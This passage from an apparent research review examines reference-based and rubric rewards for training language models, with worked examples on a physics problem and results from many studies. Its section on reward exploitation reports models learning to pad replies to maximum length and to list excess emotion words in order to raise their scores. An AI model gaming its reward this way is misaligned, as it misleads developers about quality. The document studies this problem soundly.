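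Adding up weights also hides differences between answers. B's 0.5 is the same reward that a bare "20" would earn, with no unit and no working. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make this objection to the usual formula and borrow a model from educational testing to replace it. The standard form of that model is

probability of meeting a criterion = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

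where θ is the answer's quality, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is how sharply the criterion separates good answers from bad ones. The reward is an estimate of θ from the whole pattern of verdicts. With a small Qwen model, this scored 1.7 points higher on average than ordinary GRPO across four sets of tasks. However, the approach assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. A is as good as D and will never meet "uses v² = u² − 2gh", so a better way of combining verdicts can't fully repair a criterion that shouldn't be there.

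### Checks on generated rubrics

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write rubrics for questions about images and check each rubric against the reference answer before using the rubric. They divide the criteria into essential and additional ones. When they have a trusted reference, the rubric writer must confirm that the reference meets every essential criterion. If it fails one, that criterion is wrong or unnecessary.

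For the ball question, this check would catch an essential criterion such as "discusses air resistance", which the worked solution doesn't mention, and it would also catch "obtains 40 m". But "uses v² = u² − 2gh" would pass, since the reference uses that equation. The check shows only that the reference itself would not lose marks, although the paper says it ensures that no correct response loses marks because of a faulty criterion. To protect A, the writer would have to run the same check on A, or on other correct answers that use different methods.

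The problem is probably smaller in the researchers' own data because, for at least some questions, the rubric writer had only the correct outcome, which contains no method to copy. They also have several models write rubrics and keep the criteria that most of them include. This removes one model's odd criteria, but if every model has read the same worked solution, most may include its equation. Shan and Shao describe a related option, averaging the reward over several rubrics. If half the rubrics required the equation and the other half required a valid derivation, A would score 0.825, so averaging would reduce the penalty but not remove it.

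A mistaken essential criterion is especially harmful in this system because failing any essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero. If "obtains 20 m" is the only essential criterion for the ball problem, the rule works well, lowering B from 0.5 to 0 and leaving A at 0.65. If the equation is also essential, A gets 0.

Yu and colleagues also limit what the judge can see. When a program can check a value, a model first extracts that value from the answer without seeing the correct one, and the program then compares the two. On test answers that discussed the problem but never gave a final result, this setup wrongly gave credit in 11.5% of cases, compared with 15.7% when the model had unrestricted access. Part of that increase came from the model seeing the image. The complete method beat rewards based only on the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 tests, but that comparison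 can't show how much the check against the reference contributed.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) is closer to what A needs. It compares rubrics by applying them to synthetic pairs of answers and to alternative answers, and it discourages unnecessary criteria. If the alternatives include a sound energy argument, a rubric that marks it down should do worse in the comparison. But a language model still has to recognise the argument as sound, and according to the paper, the model may misjudge answers it can't verify.

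Researchers also compare generated rubrics with those written by people. In *RubricBench* (2026), three rubric generators recovered only 35% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. Generating more criteria or refining them didn't close the gap. In *From Cases to Criteria* (2026), a system that draws on past evaluations recovered only 46%. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the human rubric is itself a reference, and a sensible criterion that its writer left out counts against the generator.

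*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) checks whether a change in an answer's score under the generated rubric also appears under an expert's rubric, instead of matching criteria one by one. If we rewrite A with the reference's equation, its score rises from 0.65 to 1.0 under the original ball rubric, but an expert would give both versions full marks. A gain like this is useless as a training target, even if the two rubrics agree on most other answers.

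A sound rubric also needs a judge that applies it correctly. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers to which a judge had given credit and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Deleting only general statements left 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit in place, respectively, so the judges did respond to the missing content, but they still gave credit far too often. Some edits may have left traces of the required content. Giving B credit for an equation that it miscopied would be a milder error of the same kind.

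Fan and Yoon also revise unclear criteria during training. They accept a revision only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to a set of trusted verdicts and preserves the original requirement. This stops the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does. The same rule would also preserve a requirement to use the reference's equation.

### What still comes from the reference

A rubric can remove the influence of the reference's wording, layout and length, because the judge no longer sees them. The judge doesn't mark D down for being three times as long as the worked solution or reward B for copying its arrangement. But the rubric writer can bring these features back as criteria. The prompts that Gunjal and colleagues used suggest optional criteria for brevity and for stating the final answer in a set form.

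The reference's facts and mistakes both carry over into the rubric. If the worked solution ended in 40 m, the rubric would probably include "obtains 40 m", and B would earn the largest weight. A judge that sees only this criterion has no derivation to check for the error. Omissions carry over too, but they do less harm than in direct comparison. A true statement missing from the reference earns no credit, but it loses none unless a criterion penalises extra material.

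A rubric still favors the reference's method whenever its writer makes that method a requirement, but the requirement is at least visible. A physics teacher could quickly read three criteria, notice that one demands a particular equation and change it before training starts. With direct comparison, the same preference would be hidden in the judge's overall score, and someone would have to grade answers like A to discover it. The implicit reward loses some of this advantage because the judge can still weigh the criteria in any way.

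## What does a model learn when it is rewarded for matching a reference?

If a grader slightly favours the reference's layout, an evaluation overstates some scores by a small amount. In training, the same preference can have a much larger effect, because the model changes in whatever direction raises its reward. GRPO, the algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used, converts the rewards for a group of answers into relative scores:

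relative score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to the ball question are all correct, and two of them copy the reference's layout. The grader gives those two 0.82 and the others 0.80. The average is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the relative scores are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the grader had given 1 to the first pair and 0 to the second. When the answers in a group differ in nothing else that affects the reward, even a tiny bias determines what the model learns from them.

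Developers often limit such changes by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved. The ideal solution to this problem has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

If a stylistic habit adds 0.05 to the reward and β is 0.01, training multiplies the odds of that habit by exp(5), or about 148. A habit that appeared in 1% of answers would end up in about 60% of them. In an evaluation, the same habit would raise an answer's score by only 0.05. These numbers are invented, and real training usually stops short of the ideal solution.

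The effect of a reference on training depends on which similarities the reward measures. Some rewards are based on how many words an answer shares with the reference. Others depend only on whether the answer reaches the same result as the reference, or on which of two answers is better.

### Shared words

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, as the reward. A model can't easily raise its BLEU score by padding, because the score depends on the share of the answer's word sequences that match the reference.

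The researchers first tested BLEU as a grader on 889 pairs of answers that users of a public website had compared. BLEU agreed with the users' choices just over 72% of the time with one reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 74.2% of the time with five references. Always picking the longer answer matched the users' choices 65.1% of the time, and two reward models reached 76.7% and 77.6%. When a very small model wrote the references, BLEU agreed with users only 60.9% of the time, which was worse than picking the longer answer.

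They then trained three models on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model's answers overlapped least with the references. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks. Imitation means supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the references word by word.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
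| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as training with the reward model, and it beat imitation on both Qwen models. A language model scored all four benchmarks, so two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model. They rated the answer from BLEU training as better than or tied with the answer from reward-model training in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. Both raters were co-authors of the paper, but they didn't know which model had written which answer.

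Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, got worse results with the same reward, BLEU. Across five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 23.8 with BLEU and 26.7 with imitation, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.6 and 36.3. Their prompts were a random sample, and GPT-4o-mini wrote all the references. Chang and colleagues had picked hard prompts, mostly about writing, and their references were a mixture of human answers and model outputs from older collections. More consistent references may have made imitation more effective in the later study. Neither paper tests this, so it is unclear when BLEU is better than imitation.

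BLEU doesn't suit mathematics well because equivalent expressions can look quite different. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics and reasoning. On the ball question, the incorrect answer B copies the reference almost line by line, so it would easily outscore the correct answer A on BLEU.

### Keywords and style checks

Jiang and colleagues designed a reward that counts only selected parts of the reference. A language model first lists the key points that an answer must address. For each point, it takes keywords from the reference, which together make up about 15% of the text. A program then finds these keywords in the reference and in the answer, keeping their order and any repeats, and calculates

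score for a key point = length of longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword sequence

The longest common subsequence is the longest list of keywords that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The content reward is the average over all the key points.

The language model also writes short programs that test features of the answer, such as its length and formatting, against the reference. The style reward is the sum of the weights of the tests the answer passes, and the total reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

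The method is meant for open-ended requests, but the ball question shows how the content formula works. Suppose there is one key point, with the keywords "v²", "v = 0", "u²/2g" and "20 m". Answer A uses energy conservation and contains only the last two, so it scores 2/4 = 0.5. Answer B contains only the first two, because its formula and result are wrong, and also scores 0.5. Answer D contains all four. If its explanations repeat "v = 0" and "20 m" once each, its sequence has six keywords and it scores 4/6, or 0.67. The correct answer A therefore gets the same score as the wrong answer B, and D loses marks for repeating correct statements.

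Jiang and colleagues' results show why repetition should be penalised. When they replaced the formula with the plain share of reference keywords that appeared in the answer, the model wrote extremely long answers that included as many keywords as possible. Its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8, below the 18.1 it got with no content reward. The table compares the full method with other kinds of training.

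| Training | Examples | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| Imitation | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| BLEU reward | 10,000 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Rubric reward | 10,000 | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Keywords and style | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Removing the style reward lowered the smaller model's score by 2.8 points. The benchmarks may partly reward the same formatting and length as the references, so the drop doesn't prove that the reference's style made the answers more useful.

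The full method uses three references for each prompt and takes the best match for each key point. If one of the three solved the ball problem by energy conservation, answer A could score much better. Using a single reference lowered the average only from 31.1 to 30.7, but references from the same model may be too similar for this comparison to show how much a different one would help.

In a separate experiment that used 10,000 mathematics problems for training, rewarding matches with parts of the written solution gave no advantage over checking only the final answer. The keyword and style reward led to an average of 51.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 51.9% for the final-answer reward.

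### A model that checks for a match

A final answer can be correct in many forms. For the ball question, "20 m", "twenty metres" and "about 65.6 feet" all give the same height, but a program that compares text would accept only the first. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a language model as a verifier to check whether an answer agrees with a free-form reference. The references cover a wide range of subjects. Experts wrote some, language models wrote others, and the rest came from text collected for training models. The reward is the verifier's confidence instead of a yes or no, so an answer with 90% confidence gets a higher reward than one with 60%.

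*RLPR* (2025) uses no verifier. Its reward is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the reference answer, measured token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Reasoning that makes this answer more likely earns a higher reward.

If the reference is just "20 m", both methods should reward A as much as a solution that uses v² = u² − 2gh. They should also reward C, whose two errors cancel, because neither method checks the argument. If the reference is the whole worked solution, a reward based on the probability of the reference would probably be lower for A, because a model is unlikely to follow an energy argument with v² = u² − 2gh.

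Researchers have mostly tested these methods on short answers. Jiang and colleagues tried the *RLPR* reward on open-ended requests, and the two Qwen models averaged 27.5 and 36.7. These averages were slightly better than those from imitating the same number of references, but worse than those from the keyword and style reward.

A verifier's mistakes also matter more in training than in evaluation. In the study of solar-cell questions, a small judge accepted 17% of wrong answers even when it was given the reference. If a verifier like this supplied the reward, the model would be rewarded for the kinds of wrong answer the verifier tends to accept, and the share it accepts could rise above 17% during training.

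### Choosing between answers with the reference in view

With the loosest reward, a judge reads two answers and the reference and picks the better answer, so neither answer has to match the reference. Shi and colleagues used this method to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, with each model judging its own answers.

In training, the model first imitated about 60,000 reference answers by DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. It then wrote five new answers to each request and compared all ten pairs using RefEval, the prompt that had raised the accuracy of small judges. The answers with the best and worst average results formed a preference pair for DPO.

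The table gives results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4's. The models in the third and later rows all started with the imitation stage. ROUGE is another measure of shared words.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitation | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
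| + ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| + own judgments, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| + own judgments with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| + trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Averaged over the two models, judging with the reference beat imitation by 20.2 points on AlpacaEval and 17.1 on Arena-Hard. It beat judging without the reference by 5.3 and 3.6 points, respectively. These averages match the detailed results. The paper also gives the gains over imitation as "up to" 19.2 and 16.5 points, but those are Llama's gains, and Qwen's were larger.

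Most of the improvement over imitation came from preference training itself, which added about 15 points on AlpacaEval and 13 on Arena-Hard without showing the judge the reference. Showing the judge the reference added only 2.3 more points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, and the scores with and without it each have an interval of at least two points either way.

The choice of benchmark also matters because the judges, GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard, favor some kinds of answers over others. They rated DeepSeek-V3's answers highly, at 84.8 and 94.9, so a model that learns to write like DeepSeek-V3 should do well whether the judges are responding to its accuracy or to its style. AlpacaEval's score adjusts for length but not for all other aspects of style. A comparison by human raters would help separate these explanations.

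When Llama's references came from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker source than DeepSeek-V3, adding the reference to the judge's prompt raised the AlpacaEval score by only 1.8 points, to 44.4, but raised the Arena-Hard score by 16.6 points, to 58.3. Replacing DeepSeek-V3's references lowered the model's score by almost 29 points on AlpacaEval but hardly at all on Arena-Hard. Both gains are positive, consistent with Shi and colleagues' conclusion that references help regardless of who writes them, but such different results make it hard to tell how much the quality of the references matters.

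The reference substantially improved both models' performance on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, it helped Llama considerably and Qwen less. The researchers suggest that a model needs more training before it can use a reference well on open-ended tasks. This resembles the earlier finding that weak judges can fail to benefit from a good reference.

### Can a reference stop a model from exploiting its reward?

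A model engages in reward hacking when it learns to score higher without doing what the developers wanted. A common method is to write longer answers, which many reward models score higher.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot for emotional support. They adapted their reward model, WorldPM, with pairs of replies in which the better one was usually longer, and the model learned to favour longer replies. The chatbot's replies soon grew to the maximum allowed length.

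The researchers then compared two rewards computed with WorldPM: its raw score, and the probability that the reply was better than a fixed, good reference reply. Replies began to grow uncontrollably long after about 3,000 samples with the raw score and about 4,000 with the reference, so the reference delayed the problem but didn't prevent it.

A little algebra suggests why. Reward models usually calculate such a probability from the difference between two scores:

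probability that the reply beats the reference = 1 / (1 + exp[−(reply's score − reference's score)])

All replies to the same message are compared with the same reference, so a reply with a higher raw score also has a higher probability of beating it. WorldPM therefore still ranks the longer replies first, and the reference only changes the gaps between rewards. If the reference scores 2, replies that score 2, 4 and 6 get rewards of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Once a reply clearly beats the reference, making it longer adds little reward.

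On this account, flattening the reward may contribute to the delay as much as the reference itself does. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the two separately, but they found that a simple win or loss against the reference delayed the problem further than the probability did. A different judge, which reasoned in writing before comparing each reply with the reference, avoided runaway length altogether. But that judge differed from WorldPM in several ways, so its success can't be attributed to the reference alone.

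A reference can also create a new way to exploit the reward. In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of people in videos and rewarded it according to how well its words matched a set of reference labels. The scoring method ignored synonyms, so adding them did not lower the score, and each new word was another chance to match a label. The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words.

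The researchers tried three penalties for naming more emotions than the reference. One of them multiplies the reward by

number of reference labels / number of words in the answer

whenever the answer has more words than there are labels. If the reference lists "surprised", "nervous" and "dissatisfied" and the model names nine emotions, it keeps a third of its reward. A stricter penalty would leave it a seventh, and a looser one would leave it half.

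All three penalties stopped the long lists. The strictest also made the reward deteriorate during training, so the researchers recommend the other two. The model scored 68.39 on the test when trained without a penalty, 68.05 with the loosest, 67.79 with the one described above and 67.44 with the strictest. The differences are small, but the model that produced the long lists scored highest. The test used the same kind of matching as the reward, so anyone who compared only the scores would have chosen that model. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports the same behaviour and nearly identical figures.

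Like the length adjustment in the summary study by Liu and colleagues, these penalties can discourage correct additions, such as a real emotion that the labels leave out.

### Style, variety and alternative methods

We might expect models rewarded for matching references to pick up the references' style, give less varied answers and abandon methods the references don't use. Researchers have only partly measured the first two effects.

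Jiang and colleagues compared the references with answers from two models, one trained by imitation and the other rewarded for keywords and style. The imitation model's answers shared more words with the references on prompts from the training set, but on new prompts the rewarded model's answers shared slightly more and were slightly closer in meaning (0.78 against 0.76, where 1 is identical). Rewards can therefore make a model's answers to unfamiliar prompts resemble the references at least as much as imitation does. Some of that resemblance may be correct content, which the comparison doesn't separate from copied style.

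A phrase that a model repeats often after training doesn't necessarily come from the references. After training with BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the larger one 27.1%, but Chang and colleagues found the word in fewer than 1% of the references. Models trained with a reward model often began with "Sure!" instead, and the Llama models rarely did either. The researchers think that training amplified a tendency already present in the Qwen models.

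To measure variety, Jiang and colleagues had each model answer the same prompt five times and calculated how much wording the answers shared. The result was 24.0 for the keyword and style reward, 23.9 for a reward model and 23.7 for Qwen's own instruction-trained version, so the reference-based reward caused no unusual loss of variety by this measure. Chang and colleagues' larger Qwen model scored 66.7 on creative tasks after training with BLEU and 67.2 after training with a reward model. That score measures the quality of the answers, which could stay the same even if the model wrote similar stories every time.

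Neither result is evidence about alternative methods. Five solutions to the ball question could all use v² = u² − 2gh and still share few words. None of these studies appears to have counted, before and after training, how often a model used a valid method missing from its references.

The formula for the ideal solution suggests that the loss could be large. Suppose that 30% of a model's correct solutions use energy conservation and the rest use the reference's equation. With the keywords above, the energy solutions earn 0.5 and the others earn 1. If β is 0.1, the odds of an energy solution fall by a factor of exp(5), and its share drops from 30% to about 0.3%. If the reward depends only on whether a solution contains "20 m", both kinds earn the same, and the formula leaves their shares unchanged.

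Researchers could run a simple, direct test by training copies of one model on problems with several known methods, using references with different methods for each copy. Experts would then sort the correct solutions by method. If each copy stops using the methods missing from its own references, the references are the likely cause. If all the copies end up using the same method, the cause is probably the training procedure or a tendency the model already had.
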